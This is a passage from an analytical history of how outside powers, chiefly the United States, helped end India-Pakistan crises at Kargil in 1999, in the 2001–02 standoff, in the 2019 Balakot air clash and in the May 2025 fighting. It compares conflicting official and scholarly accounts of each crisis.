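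These accounts are partly compatible. An army might move missiles or warheads as a precaution, and American intelligence might detect the movement, even if the army had no ability or intention to launch a strike. The accounts disagree more about how dangerous this was. Talbott writes that Clinton thought the world was closer to nuclear war than during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Lavoy writes in his introduction to the volume that Kargil did not come close to causing one. Without access to the underlying intelligence, a reader can reasonably believe that Pakistan did something that alarmed the Americans, and doubt that a nuclear attack was near.

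Clinton's belief mattered even if it was exaggerated. Hoyt thinks fear of escalation drew Clinton personally into the diplomacy. Kydd's model suggests that Sharif had reason to discount a warning from a mediator so eager to prevent war. Some Pakistani newspapers later reported that the Americans had invented the nuclear threat to make Sharif withdraw, but Riedel rejected that claim.

### Had India already won?

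A simpler explanation for Pakistan's retreat is that India was advancing. The historian Taylor Branch wrote in his book on his conversations with Clinton that the Indians "saw nothing to mediate" because they were winning (quoted in Rediff, 2013). On this view, Sharif went to Washington because his army was losing, and the Americans helped him present a defeat as diplomacy.

Events on the battlefield explain much of why the war ended. Sharif had asked the Americans to stop India's counterattack, which he would have had little reason to do if his troops had been secure. His month of contacts with Vajpayee also shows he was looking for a way out before Clinton threatened him at Blair House. Some Pakistanis still believe Kargil was a victory that politicians gave away, a belief that Tellis and colleagues call fundamentally false in its details.

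But India's gains do not explain why Pakistan left in July without the concessions it wanted, because Pakistani soldiers could have made India fight for each remaining height, perhaps until winter. Riedel feared that India would tire of losing soldiers in uphill attacks and open another front on more favourable ground elsewhere along the Line of Control. American pressure probably shortened the war and lowered the risk of a wider one, but there is much less reason to think that it decided who would hold the mountains.

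Shamshad Ahmad, Pakistan's foreign secretary at the time, argues that the intervention prevented a settlement. In Kashmir Times' *Trump's Boast Rekindles Kargil's Buried Secret*, he says that India and Pakistan were close to signing an agreement that would have let Pakistan save face when someone on the Pakistani side leaked it to the Americans. The two prime ministers did speak by telephone at least five times during the war, according to Dawn's *Nawaz, Vajpayee spoke over phone in midst of Kargil war, says book* (2020). But Sharif gave Clinton a different reason for the failure, saying that India had changed its mind, and Riedel reports that Vajpayee refused to negotiate under the threat of aggression. A private deal was possible, but Ahmad's claim is not enough to show that one was close.

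American pressure is a weaker explanation for India's restraint. India had ordered its aircraft to stay on its side of the Line of Control by the time the air strikes began, before Clinton sent his letters in June. The hope of winning foreign support may have influenced that order, as Yusuf argues, but Clinton's demands cannot have caused it. His demands may have helped India stick to the order by offering another way to get the Pakistanis out.

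### Pressure on one side

Washington relied mainly on two of a mediator's five functions, pressure and political cover. It threatened Pakistan's IMF loan and threatened to blame Pakistan publicly. It gave Sharif cover through a presidential meeting, a vague statement and Clinton's promise to take a personal interest in the talks. Clinton also supplied information. He told Sharif what American intelligence believed about Sharif's own army, and he kept Vajpayee informed by telephone. There was no formal guarantee and no outside body to verify the withdrawal, although Riedel says Clinton pressed India for a ceasefire once the Pakistanis were back across the line.

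Washington described its messages in June as a call for restraint on both sides, but it threatened only Pakistan. Clinton assured Vajpayee that he would not reward the intrusion or mediate over Kashmir. When Clinton rang him during the break at Blair House, Vajpayee asked what Clinton wanted him to say. Riedel writes that "there was no give in New Delhi and none was asked for". Pressing only Pakistan suited a war in which one side had crossed a recognised line and could end the crisis by going back. Talbott said in an interview reported by Dawn that Vajpayee trusted Clinton enough to put aside some of his scepticism about American mediation.

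The political cover did not protect Sharif for long. Talbott writes that the Americans wanted to get Pakistan's soldiers out and also improve Sharif's chances of political survival. In September Sharif sent his brother to Washington, supposedly to discuss Kashmir, but he wanted to talk only about how the United States could help keep Sharif in power. On 12 October Sharif tried to remove Musharraf while the general was abroad, and the army overthrew Sharif.

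## How was war averted in the standoff of 2001–02?

Pervez Musharraf, the general behind the Kargil operation, was ruling Pakistan when the next crisis came. India massed its army on the border in December 2001, kept it there for ten months and twice seemed about to attack. Each time Musharraf, under American pressure, publicly promised to rein in militants based in Pakistan, and India held back. How much those promises mattered depends on whether India's leaders intended to attack, and they have given contradictory answers.

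Most of the evidence comes from two sets of interviews. Polly Nayak, a former American intelligence official, and Michael Krepon of the Stimson Center interviewed two dozen members of the Bush administration for *US Crisis Management in South Asia's Twin Peaks Crisis* (2006), which Rediff quoted at length. Stolar interviewed Indian leaders and officers for *To the Brink* (2008). Less is known about Pakistan's calculations than about India's.

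### Three weeks to deploy

On 13 December 2001 five gunmen drove up to India's parliament in a car disguised as an official vehicle and fought the guards for half an hour. Twelve people died, including the attackers. No politician was hurt, but much of the country's leadership was inside the building. India blamed Lashkar-e-Taiba, a militant group operating from Pakistan. It demanded that Pakistan shut down both Lashkar-e-Taiba and another militant group called Jaish-e-Mohammed, freeze their money and detain their leaders. Vajpayee, still India's prime minister, ordered the armed forces to mobilise. On 21 December he also recalled India's high commissioner (its ambassador) from Islamabad, a step neither country had taken since the 1971 war.

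India sent about half a million soldiers to the border, and Pakistan's response brought the total to nearly a million. India said on 2 January that the deployment was complete. Brajesh Mishra, Vajpayee's national security adviser, told Stolar that the forces were ready to cross by 6 or 7 January, a little over three weeks after the attack.

Pakistan was badly placed at first. It had moved two army corps to the Afghan border to help the Americans catch fleeing al-Qaeda fighters, and had to rush them back. One Indian officer recalled reports from the front that Pakistani soldiers were laying rocks in place of mines until the mines arrived.

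### Musharraf's January speech

The Bush administration was preoccupied with the war in Afghanistan. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, told Nayak and Krepon that when militants attacked the state assembly in Srinagar, in Indian Kashmir, in October, it caused no alarm in Washington. He and his superior, Colin Powell, handled most of the crisis because the White House and the Pentagon were focused on the war.

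After the parliament attack, the first American official to see India's leaders found Mishra red-faced with anger and convinced that Washington did not take Pakistan's support for terrorism seriously. President George W. Bush telephoned Vajpayee and Musharraf to urge patience. According to the Herald, a Pakistani magazine, Musharraf told Powell on 29 December that India had moved its forces from Assam, in the far north-east, to the Pakistani border, as it had done only in the war years of 1965 and 1971. Tony Blair visited both countries in early January.

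American officials then learned that Musharraf was planning a speech. They saw it as their best chance to reduce the tension and sent him detailed advice on what to say. Armitage told India's ambassador in Washington, Lalit Mansingh, that the Indians would be very pleased with the speech and should wait for it. Mansingh took this to mean that the United States would guarantee Musharraf's promises. China may have helped too. At an event covered in South Asian Voices' *SAV in DC*, Nayak said Beijing had privately been "quite firm" with Pakistan about terrorism.

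On 12 January Musharraf said on television that no organisation could carry on terrorism in the name of Kashmir. Mishra told Stolar that India's Cabinet Committee on Security had already decided unanimously to cross the border but postponed the attack because of the speech. He added that the Americans had asked India to hear Musharraf out first. If Mishra is right, this is unusually direct evidence that a mediator prevented a war.

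But the foreign minister, Jaswant Singh, who sat on the same committee, told Stolar that there had been no risk of a full-scale war or even of crossing the Line of Control. Out of respect for a colleague, he declined to explain the contradiction. The officials also disagreed about what kind of war India had in mind. Mishra described an all-out war, while Vikram Sood, who ran India's foreign intelligence service, had judged that only a short, limited one was possible. Yusuf and Zeb write of a planned commando operation.

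A press report from the time fits Singh's version better. Dawn, citing the New York Times, reported on 11 January that India had privately hinted that it would take no unprovoked military action while American-led diplomacy continued. Yet a senior Indian officer in Punjab told Stolar that he had orders to attack at about that date. Both accounts could be true if the army had its orders but the politicians had kept the final decision. In that case, the speech made it easier for them to decide against an attack but did not reverse a settled decision.

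### American forces in Pakistan

The United States had its own stake in the crisis. Its forces were using Pakistani bases for the war in Afghanistan, and it wanted Pakistan's army to cut off al-Qaeda's retreat from Tora Bora, a mountain stronghold near the border. One American specialist told Nayak and Krepon that managing tensions between India and Pakistan had become a way to keep Afghan policy on track. Washington therefore had a strong reason to intervene, but punishing Musharraf would have risked losing help it needed.

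The American presence was also an obstacle to an Indian attack, since strikes on Pakistan might have killed Americans or disrupted their war. The Herald suggests that the American fleet in the Indian Ocean may explain why India's navy, unlike its air force, took little part in the build-up.

But the American troops in Pakistan could also have encouraged India. According to Brookings' *Musharraf's Big Move*, Indian leaders appeared to think that Pakistan could not resort to nuclear threats while those troops were there. That would have made a raid on militant camps look safer. Brookings added that a withdrawal of American troops from the region would be one sign that war was coming.

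### Kaluchak and the Armitage pledge

On 14 May 2002 three men disguised as Indian soldiers attacked an army camp at Kaluchak, in Jammu. Thirty people died, including soldiers' wives and children in the family quarters. A week later Vajpayee told troops in Kashmir that the time had come for "a decisive battle". On 25 May Pakistan tested a missile that could carry a nuclear warhead to most of India's large cities. Most of the Americans Nayak and Krepon interviewed found this second peak of the crisis more worrying than the first.

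Musharraf spoke on television again on 27 May and said Pakistan would never allow the export of terrorism. Mishra says this speech led India to hold back from attacking, as it had once before, and that the crisis was then over. Singh called the speech "disappointing and dangerous" at a press conference the next day. Artillery fire continued, and Pakistan cut the power at night in parts of its side of Kashmir for fear of air raids.

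Foreign leaders now put pressure on both governments. Vajpayee told Blair that India's patience was running out, and the British foreign secretary, Jack Straw, visited both capitals. Bush said publicly that Musharraf must "live up to his word" and stop militants crossing the Line of Control, as PBS (2002) reported. The Russian president, Vladimir Putin, met Vajpayee and Musharraf separately at a summit in Kazakhstan on 4 June. Vajpayee refused to meet Musharraf there, and Mishra told Stolar that the Indians had decided this before leaving Delhi.

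Armitage reached Islamabad on 6 June and spent nearly two hours with Musharraf. He came away believing that Musharraf had promised, and confirmed more than once, to end infiltration into Indian Kashmir permanently. According to Nayak and Krepon, Armitage and Musharraf discussed making the promise public but apparently did not discuss who would be told. Armitage took the promise to Delhi the next day and, according to a 2008 Stimson Center article by Krepon, announced it there at the Indians' request.

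Singh called the pledge "a step forward" and said India would respond if it could verify that Pakistan was keeping it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *India, Pakistan tone down vitriol*. Within about three days India had ordered its warships back to port, reopened its airspace to Pakistani aircraft and begun appointing a new high commissioner. The armies stayed where they were until October, after state elections in Indian Kashmir.

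American analysts usually treat Armitage's visit as the turning point, but the Indians Stolar interviewed did not. Vikram Sood barely remembered it and said that India calmed down because it had made its point and had to live with its neighbour. Singh said that many people claim credit when a complex situation eases. Mishra said that tension had fallen before Armitage arrived. His account is hard to reconcile with Singh's press conference, and India took its first visible steps back only after the visit. Indian officials also had a reason to play down foreign help, because their government had long opposed mediation. According to Dawn, Armitage said soon after the visit that Washington had no plans to become a formal mediator.

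### The travel warnings

On 31 May, between Musharraf's speech and Armitage's visit, the State Department urged Americans to leave India. A week earlier it had only advised them to put off travelling there. An official quoted by VOA estimated that 60,000 private American citizens were in the country.

The warning may have put more pressure on India than its drafters intended. That August, the New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman argued that it had alarmed the foreign clients of India's technology companies, and that the companies' executives had then urged the Indian government to ease the crisis. On this view, commercial interests restrained India more than diplomacy did.

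The officials who spoke to Stolar remembered being irritated by the warning rather than restrained by it. Mansingh called it an "important miscalculation" based on a worst-case reading of India's intentions. C. V. Ranganathan, who chaired a board of retired officials advising the government on security, could not understand why Washington had taken such a drastic step. These complaints do not prove that the warning had no effect, because a government that had given in to business pressure would be unlikely to admit it.

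The timing is a better reason for doubt. India began to stand down ten days after the warning, but Armitage delivered the pledge in between, so the two effects can't be separated. If Mishra is right that India had already shelved its attack on 27 May, the warning came too late to prevent one, though it could still have made a long confrontation look expensive. The warning could also have convinced Pakistan that an attack was close, by sending foreigners rushing to the airports.

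### Other reasons India did not attack

India's slow mobilisation is one alternative explanation. It took three weeks, which gave Pakistan time to bring troops back from the Afghan border and Washington time to work on Musharraf's speech. But Indian commanders still thought in January that they had a clear advantage. General Sundararajan Padmanabhan, the army chief, said later that his aims were achievable in January and became steadily less so by March, as Pakistan strengthened its defences.

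By May India's troops were in position, and its defence secretary claimed they could strike at three hours' notice. The difficulty now was that an attack might achieve little. An officer in Rajasthan thought the army would need 10 to 20 more days of fighting than in January, and the corps commander in Kashmir expected heavy losses for limited gains. Military conditions therefore explain India's restraint in the summer better than its restraint in the winter.

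Sumit Ganguly and Devin Hagerty, scholars quoted by Stolar, argue that fear of Pakistan's nuclear weapons ultimately held India back. The Indians whom Stolar interviewed denied it. Mishra thought that saner voices in Pakistan would prevent a nuclear attack, and Singh wrote in his memoirs that "a nuclear dimension just did not exist". But leaders rarely like to admit that an enemy's threats worked, and nuclear weapons had some effect on Vikram Sood's assessment. He thought that India could fight Pakistan only briefly and for limited aims because both countries had them.

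The army seems to have planned for more than that. Padmanabhan dismissed air strikes on training camps as futile and spoke of destroying Pakistan's weapons and capturing territory. At about the same time, Khalid Kidwai, the general in charge of Pakistan's nuclear planning, told Italian researchers what might lead Pakistan to use nuclear weapons, including the loss of a large part of its territory or of its land or air forces. Deterrence may have made India's politicians cautious, but it had not led to a war plan that clearly avoided inflicting such losses.

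India's leaders also had doubts about going to war. In notes from the start of the standoff, Singh listed its aims as defeating infiltration without a conflict and containing the public demand to teach Pakistan a lesson. He wrote that his hardest task was persuading the military chiefs to see restraint as an asset. Even Mishra, who says that India was about to go to war, told Stolar that the government was reluctant to fight and used every opportunity to postpone fighting. Krepon likewise says that American diplomacy helped two leaders avoid a war that neither wanted.

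This reluctance makes American diplomacy more important. Vajpayee had promised his public a decisive response and could not easily stand down without concessions from Pakistan. Musharraf's speeches and the June pledge gave him these. The mobilisation had helped to produce them by making Washington press Pakistan, which is one reason to ask whether moral hazard played a part. India's government was probably not set on war, but the United States gave it reasons to wait at two moments when another attack or a missed signal could have started the fighting.

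### What became of the pledge

The pledge had some effect at first. In June a military source in Delhi told The Independent that Indian forces had detected no infiltration for two weeks, at a time of year when they would normally catch at least 20 or 30 people. India had also intercepted messages in which militants complained of Musharraf's "treason". The corps commander in Kashmir said the drop began with the speech of 27 May, so Armitage may have nominally made permanent a halt that had already begun.

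Within about two weeks of Armitage's visit, Musharraf seemed to be backing away, denying in an interview with American journalists that he had promised a permanent halt. Powell telephoned him, and the State Department said Musharraf then repeated the pledge (Gollust 2002, *Powell-Musharraf*). The department's spokesman also publicly confirmed that Musharraf had given Armitage the assurance on 6 June, according to a transcript in Outlook India.

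When Armitage returned in August, he acknowledged "some obvious infiltration", according to Outlook India, but passed on Pakistan's assurance that its government was not sponsoring it. When he visited again later, India was still complaining of cross-border terrorism, and he was answering questions about another promise from Musharraf, this time to close militant camps, according to Dawn.

The pledge was therefore a weak guarantee. Armitage was less sure of it in private than in public. In January, American diplomats had been willing to give assurances on Pakistan's behalf, but in June, Mishra recalled, Armitage told the Indians that this was what Pakistan was saying and that they could decide what to do about it. India checked for itself by counting infiltrators. When Musharraf wavered, Washington got him to repeat the pledge, but it could not make the halt in infiltration last while it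 also needed his help in Afghanistan. The Arms Control Association's *The Pulwama Crisis* reviews a series of such bargains, in which outsiders offered to press Pakistan in return for Indian restraint, and concludes that the outsiders never applied that pressure effectively.

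## Who ended the air clash of February 2019?

After the standoff of 2001–02, India grew less willing to hold back while foreign governments pressed Pakistan about militants. In February 2019 it bombed a target inside Pakistan. Pakistan struck back the next day, and India reportedly threatened a missile attack. The crisis eased when Pakistan released an Indian pilot it had captured. Indian, Pakistani and American officials have all claimed credit for that. Two senior Americans who made calls during the crisis disagree about how serious the danger was.

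### Two air raids and a captured pilot

On 14 February 2019 a suicide bomber drove a car full of explosives into a convoy of Indian paramilitary police near Pulwama, in Indian Kashmir. Jaish-e-Mohammed, one of the groups that India had told Pakistan in 2001 to shut down, claimed the attack. Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, faced a general election that spring.

India called its high commissioner in Islamabad, Ajay Bisaria, back to Delhi the next day. In *Pulwama*, his account of the crisis, Bisaria recalls warning ministers that their diplomatic options were limited. India's army chief told him that a reprisal much bigger than the 2016 raids was coming soon.

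At about 3.30 a.m. on 26 February, Indian Mirage jets dropped five bombs near Balakot on what India called a Jaish-e-Mohammed training camp. The jets spent four minutes in Pakistani airspace. India said the strike had killed a very large number of militants, while Pakistan said the bombs had hit an empty hillside. In an article for the Arms Control Association that May, Yusuf noted that all independent accounts found only limited damage.

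Pakistan replied in daylight on 27 February, about 30 hours later, dropping munitions near Indian military sites in Kashmir. According to Yusuf and Zeb, Pakistan's leaders had decided that its aircraft would lock on to the targets but miss by 500 yards, to show they could have hit them. In the air battle that followed, Pakistan shot down an Indian MiG-21 and captured its pilot, Wing Commander Abhinandan Varthaman. Videos of him, bloodied and blindfolded, spread online within hours. India says it shot down a Pakistani F-16, which Pakistan denies.

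Accounts of the missile threat are less consistent. That afternoon Pakistan's foreign secretary, Tehmina Janjua, was meeting the American, British and French envoys. One diplomat later told Bisaria that at 5.45 p.m. Janjua stopped to read out a message from the army saying that India had nine missiles pointed at Pakistan and would launch them that day. She asked the envoys to alert their capitals and urge India not to escalate.

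According to a Reuters report carried by VOA, India's national security adviser, Ajit Doval, called Asim Munir, the head of Pakistan's main intelligence agency, on a secure line that evening and said that India was prepared to escalate. A Pakistani minister told Reuters that India had threatened to fire six missiles and that Pakistan had promised to fire three for every one. An Indian official said he knew of no such threat. But according to CISS, a Pakistani think tank, Modi told an election rally in April that India had had 12 missiles ready. In *Night of Murder*, the American arms-control scholar Jeffrey Lewis points out that it could all have been a bluff.

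Around midnight, Pakistan's high commissioner to India rang Bisaria to say that Imran Khan, Pakistan's prime minister, wanted to speak to Modi. Bisaria checked, then replied that Modi was unavailable but offered to pass on an urgent message. He got no call back. The following afternoon, Khan finished a speech in parliament without mentioning the pilot. His foreign minister, Shah Mahmood Qureshi, prompted him, and he got up again to announce the release. Pakistan handed Varthaman over at the border on the evening of 1 March.

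### Washington's early signals

The day after the Pulwama bombing, John Bolton, President Trump's national security adviser, telephoned Doval. India announced afterwards that Bolton had "supported India's right to self-defence against cross-border terrorism". The Wire's *US Backs India's Right to Self-Defence, Drops Customary Call for Restraint* (2019) pointed out that the usual American call for restraint was missing. Bolton's tweet about the conversation offered condolences and told Pakistan to crack down on Jaish-e-Mohammed, but did not mention self-defence. However, Rediff's *US supports India's 'right to self-defence'* (2019) reported that he had told an Indian news agency much the same as the official Indian version, so India had not invented the phrase.

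Daniel Markey, interviewed by South Asian Voices (2025), said that such mixed messages gave India a kind of green light for its first strike. Yusuf thinks this was roughly what Washington intended. India would vent its anger, and the Americans would persuade Pakistan not to retaliate, just as Pakistan had not retaliated in 2016. Mike Pompeo, the secretary of state, described the Balakot raid as a "counter-terrorism action". South Asian Voices' *Pulwama, Balakot, and the Evolving Role of Third Parties in India-Pakistan Crises* calls that wording unprecedented.

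Markey and Yusuf are inferring what Indian leaders thought. Bisaria, who briefed the members of the cabinet's security committee before the strike, recalls a belief that the world would support a proportionate response, but no discussion of American consent. India also had its own reasons to act. Modi had presented the 2016 raids as a deterrent, but the Pulwama bombing had shown that they were not, and he was about to face an election. India had not told Washington of its plans before the 2016 raids. Bolton's words probably made a strike look less risky, but there is little sign that India would have held back without them.

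The early signals did more obvious harm in Pakistan. Qureshi had asked to speak to Pompeo before the Indian strike, but the call was slow to come, and some Pakistanis suspected that Washington was giving India time to act. When Pompeo spoke to him after Balakot, he urged Pakistan to avoid military action. Pakistan's leaders feared that leaving a second strike unanswered would make such strikes routine. They doubted American assurances that India would stop there, and retaliated without telling Washington.

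American officials began trying to restrain both sides only after the air battle and the reports about missiles. Markey sees the same delay in 2025.

### A night of telephone calls

Trump, Pompeo and Bolton were then in Hanoi for a summit with the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un. In his memoir, *Never Give an Inch*, quoted in The Wire (2023), Pompeo describes being woken to speak to his Indian counterpart, who believed that Pakistan had begun preparing nuclear weapons for a strike and said that India was considering its own escalation. Pompeo asked him to do nothing for the moment. He then reached General Qamar Bajwa, Pakistan's army chief, who said the report was untrue and that he believed India was preparing its nuclear weapons. Pompeo writes that American officials needed a few hours to convince each side that the other was not preparing for nuclear war, and that "no other nation" could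 have done it (quoted in The Friday Times, *Pakistan Was Preparing Nuclear Attack After Balakot Airstrike, Pompeo Claims*).

Some details of Pompeo's account are doubtful. He calls his Indian counterpart "him", but India's foreign minister was a woman, Sushma Swaraj. He may have meant Doval, with whom he says he worked more closely. A week after the air battle, a State Department spokesman said Pompeo had spoken to Doval, Swaraj and Qureshi, but did not mention Bajwa. Yusuf and Zeb write that Pakistani decision-makers saw no real threat that India would fit nuclear warheads to its missiles, which is hard to reconcile with what Pompeo says Bajwa told him. Reuters found no suggestion that the missiles were anything but conventional.

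Bisaria says Pompeo "seemed to have overstated the case", exaggerating both the danger and the American role. But by his own account, the American and British ambassadors in Delhi worked with their colleagues in Islamabad to convince Pakistan that India was serious. During the night they told India's foreign secretary that Pakistan was ready to de-escalate and would return the pilot the next day. When Bisaria went back to Islamabad in March, his brief included thanking the United States, the United Kingdom, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) for helping to defuse the crisis.

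Bisaria disagrees with Pompeo most sharply about the nuclear danger. He thought Pakistan's nuclear signals were meant to make it look readier to use the weapons than it was. He was in Delhi with the foreign ministry's crisis team, so he was well placed to know what India's diplomats were doing, but he may not have known everything Doval told the Americans. He also had a competing explanation to defend, since he credits India's "coercive diplomacy" with the result.

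Bolton's memoir supports Bisaria on the danger. Bolton writes that the crisis passed after hours of phone calls, "perhaps because, in substance, there never really had been one", according to ThePrint's *India-Pakistan Balakot tensions were never really a crisis 'in substance'*. His testimony is useful because he had made some of the calls himself and could have claimed to have helped prevent a nuclear war. But he was less dismissive when an Indian journalist challenged him about it, calling the episode "potentially a very significant military confrontation" (Chengappa 2020, *LAC Clash Raises Serious Questions About China's Intentions*).

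Each side had grounds for alarm even if neither was preparing a nuclear attack. Pakistan convened its National Command Authority, which controls its nuclear weapons, and its military spokesman told reporters he hoped they knew what that meant. India deployed a nuclear-capable submarine and, according to Indian press reports cited by Yusuf and Zeb, missiles that could carry either conventional or nuclear warheads. An official in either capital could have misread these moves, or found it useful to make them sound as threatening as possible to the Americans. Pompeo concedes he does not know precisely how close the two countries came to nuclear war. His calls may have calmed real fears even if nobody had planned an attack.

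### Saudi Arabia, the UAE and China

The Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, visited Pakistan three days after the Pulwama bombing, then India. He signed $20 billion in investment deals in Islamabad, and his minister Adel al-Jubeir promised to try to ease the tension, according to The Daily Star's *Saudi vows to ease tensions*. That offer did not prevent the air strikes. Al-Jubeir returned to Islamabad on 7 March, and Bajwa thanked him for "taking on the mantle of peace effort", as Dawn reported. By then the pilot had been home for six days, so this visit cannot have led to his release.

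The Emirati contact is better timed. The UAE government told Reuters that Abu Dhabi's crown prince, Mohammed bin Zayed, had talked with both Modi and Khan. Bisaria writes that India was also sending its warnings to Pakistan through the UAE and Saudi Arabia.

Mohan (2019), in *Raja Mandala*, cites media reports that both Gulf states pressed Pakistan to free Varthaman, and notes that Pakistan depended on them for financial bailouts. That dependence clearly gave them leverage, but it is undocumented whether either threatened to withhold money or offered more. Pakistan's information minister called the two crown princes' role "commendable" on 3 March, but a government that needed their loans was very unlikely to say otherwise. Arab News' *Pakistan says Saudi, UAE crown princes played 'commendable' role in India crisis* (2019) also reported that, according to experts, Pakistan had hoped for a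 better and more visible response from the Arab world.

Less is known about China's role. The Pakistani minister who spoke to Reuters said that Beijing had intervened, and China's foreign ministry did not comment. Bisaria writes that China offered to send a deputy minister to both countries and that India politely declined. China's clearest contribution came after the clash, when the United States and its allies renewed the effort to put Masood Azhar, the leader of Jaish-e-Mohammed, on a United Nations terrorism list. China had repeatedly blocked earlier attempts, but it dropped its objection on 1 May, giving Modi a diplomatic success during the election.

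### Why Pakistan released the pilot

Yusuf and Zeb say the release was Pakistan's own choice. Citing conversations with senior Pakistani officers, they write that Bajwa suggested it and Khan agreed. Pakistan had shown it could hit back, and it wanted to stop there. Zahir Kazmi, a brigadier who advises the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal, described the release as "a deliberate de-escalatory move, not a concession".

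Yusuf's earlier article gives Washington more credit. In May 2019 he wrote that, within a day of the Indian pilot's capture, the United States had "persuaded Pakistan to announce his release". Yusuf then served in Pakistan's government until 2022. He may have learned more in office, or come to favour the version that suited Pakistan better.

Indian leaders say their own threats ended the clash. Modi told voters that if Pakistan had not announced the pilot's return, there would have been a "night of bloodshed", in Bisaria's translation. Modi was campaigning and had reason to boast, but some Pakistani evidence supports him. Khan told parliament that there had been a threat of a missile attack the night before and that it "got defused". A Pakistani member of parliament later recalled that Qureshi's legs were shaking at a closed meeting about the release.

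India's threat is difficult to separate from foreign pressure, because foreigners helped to deliver it. In one version that Yusuf and Zeb report, Bolton warned Islamabad that India would attack unless Pakistan freed the pilot by a certain time. In another, Pakistan learned of the missiles from its own intelligence and alerted the major powers. Reuters' sources say the Americans sought both the pilot's quick release and an assurance from India that it would not fire. That amounted to an exchange, which either government would have found awkward to propose in public.

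India and Pakistan could have arranged the captured pilot's release without the Americans. Doval and Munir had their secure line, and the two armies' operations chiefs had a weekly hotline call scheduled for the night after the Balakot strike. But Modi did not take Khan's call, and a promise relayed by Washington and London may have been more credible than one made directly by an enemy. Using intermediaries also let Khan present the release as a peace gesture rather than a response to an ultimatum.

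Pakistan would probably have returned Varthaman eventually. During the Kargil war it had returned another captured Indian pilot after eight days. In 2019 it announced the release in little more than a day, before India had settled on a further military response. India's threat and the foreign calls explain the speed of the release better than the release itself. Most likely, Pakistan's army already wanted to end the crisis and moved faster because it took the threat seriously, with American and British diplomats carrying the messages. Gulf pressure may also have helped, but the evidence for it is weaker.

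Knowing the order of events inside Pakistan's government on 27 February would settle more of this. Pakistan must have decided on the release before Khan's speech, because the American and British envoys passed the decision to Delhi overnight. Yusuf and Zeb do not say when Bajwa first proposed it. If he did so before the missile warning reached Janjua at 5.45 p.m., the case that Pakistan chose freely would be much stronger. If it was only after he spoke to Pompeo, American diplomacy would deserve more of the credit. It is also unclear whether Modi had ordered a missile strike or only wanted Pakistan to think that he might.

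## What stopped the four days of fighting in May 2025?

On the afternoon of 10 May 2025, an Indian and a Pakistani general agreed over the hotline between their directors general of military operations to stop firing at 5 p.m. The American vice-president and secretary of state had been calling both governments since the evening before. President Trump says he ended the conflict by threatening tariffs. India says nobody mediated, while Pakistan thanks Washington. The American calls probably helped persuade Pakistan to ask for a ceasefire on the morning of 10 May, but their effect on India's actions is harder to show.

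### The rise in violence

India's first strikes came shortly after midnight on 7 May and did not target Pakistan's air defences. Within hours Pakistan appears to have shot down several Indian aircraft. Pakistan claims six, and Clary, in his study for the Stimson Center, finds evidence for up to four. He thinks the fighting could have ended there, since each side had shown that it could hurt the other.

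Instead the fighting spread. India says hundreds of Pakistani drones probed its defences over the next two nights, and India replied with drone attacks on Pakistani radars, including one in Lahore. Pakistan denied sending any drones, so its public saw each Indian reply as a fresh attack. On the night of 9–10 May, India struck at least eleven military sites, mostly air bases, and Pakistan fired short-range ballistic missiles at bases in India. Satellite images confirm strikes on most of the Pakistani air bases India named, but show almost no damage in India.

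### The last day, in Indian time

India is half an hour ahead of Pakistan and, in May, nine and a half hours ahead of Washington. Most of the times below come from Clary. Others come from two CNN reports, Treene's *Vance called Indian prime minister to encourage ceasefire talks* and Sehgal, Saifi and colleagues' *Missiles, drones and airstrikes, until a sudden ceasefire* (2025). Some also come from a Reuters reconstruction published by BusinessWorld, *How India and Pakistan pulled back from the brink*.

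| Indian time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 May, evening | Alarming intelligence reaches senior officials in Washington |
| About 9.30 p.m. | Vice-President JD Vance speaks to Modi; at about the same time Pakistan's military spokesman rejects calls to de-escalate |
| 10 May, soon after midnight | India apparently intercepts a Pakistani missile near Sirsa, 130 km from the border |
| After 1.40 a.m. | Pakistani missiles attack air bases in Indian Punjab, according to India |
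| 2.39 a.m. | A resident hears the first explosion at Nur Khan air base, near Islamabad (Clary puts the strike at about 3 a.m.) |
| By 5.30 a.m. | Pakistan announces its own operation against Indian bases |
| 8 a.m. | Pakistan's military says the prime minister has called a meeting of the National Command Authority |
| About 8.30 a.m. | The State Department announces that Secretary of State Marco Rubio has spoken to Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir |
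| 9.15 a.m. | Pakistan's DGMO rings his Indian counterpart, who does not pick up |
| About 11 a.m. | Pakistan's defence minister says no National Command Authority meeting is scheduled; Indian officials say they will not escalate if Pakistan does not |
| About 11.30 a.m. | The State Department announces that Rubio has spoken to India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar |
| Soon after noon | Pakistan repeats its request for a DGMO call through its mission in Delhi |
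| 1.15 p.m. | The DGMOs speak briefly |
| About 3.30 p.m. | The DGMOs agree to stop firing at 5 p.m. |
| 5.25 p.m. | Trump announces the ceasefire on social media |
| About 6 p.m. | India confirms it |

Pakistan says it attacked only after India struck Nur Khan that night, while India says its own bases were already under attack by then. Clary doubts that either government could have known "whose turn it was". A Pakistani official told Sehgal and colleagues that Islamabad had thought diplomacy was still under way, was shocked by the Indian strikes, and hit back harder than planned.

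The announcement about the National Command Authority was the most open nuclear signal of the conflict, and Pakistan withdrew it after about three hours. South Asia analyst Michael Kugelman told Reuters it may have been an indirect request for outside mediation. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, said there had been no cause for concern. Clary suggests the announcement may have prompted Rubio's call to Munir, and that Pakistan then withdrew it to give the ceasefire talks more time.

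The order of events that morning affects who can claim credit for the ceasefire. India dates the ceasefire from Pakistan's attempts to reach India's director general of military operations, which began at 9.15. By then Washington had announced that Rubio had spoken to Munir. Clary thinks Rubio obtained Munir's agreement to seek a ceasefire in that conversation, or in one with Dar soon afterwards. If he is right, Pakistan's request to India resulted partly from American diplomacy. But the order of calls also fits the possibility that Pakistan's army had already decided to stop fighting and told Rubio so.

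### Washington's change of mind

The Trump administration had kept its distance after Pahalgam. On 25 April Trump said that India and Pakistan would get it "figured out one way or the other". In *The United States' Role in the Recent India-Pakistan Crisis*, Bhardwaj (2025) points out that no senior American went to Delhi or Islamabad in the two weeks before India struck, although such visits had been usual in earlier crises. In a Fox News interview on 8 May, Vance called the war "none of our business" and said that America could not tell either side to lay down its arms. He spoke to Modi by phone less than a day after the interview aired.

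The reversal was less abrupt in private. Rubio, who was also acting national security adviser, had been calling both governments since 6 May to find out what terms each might accept. American officials told Treene that by 9 May they believed India and Pakistan were not talking to each other. Pakistan had tried to prepare for this shortly before the fighting by making its intelligence chief, Asim Malik, national security adviser as well, which gave Ajit Doval a counterpart in Islamabad again. Pakistan's military later said the two had not spoken directly.

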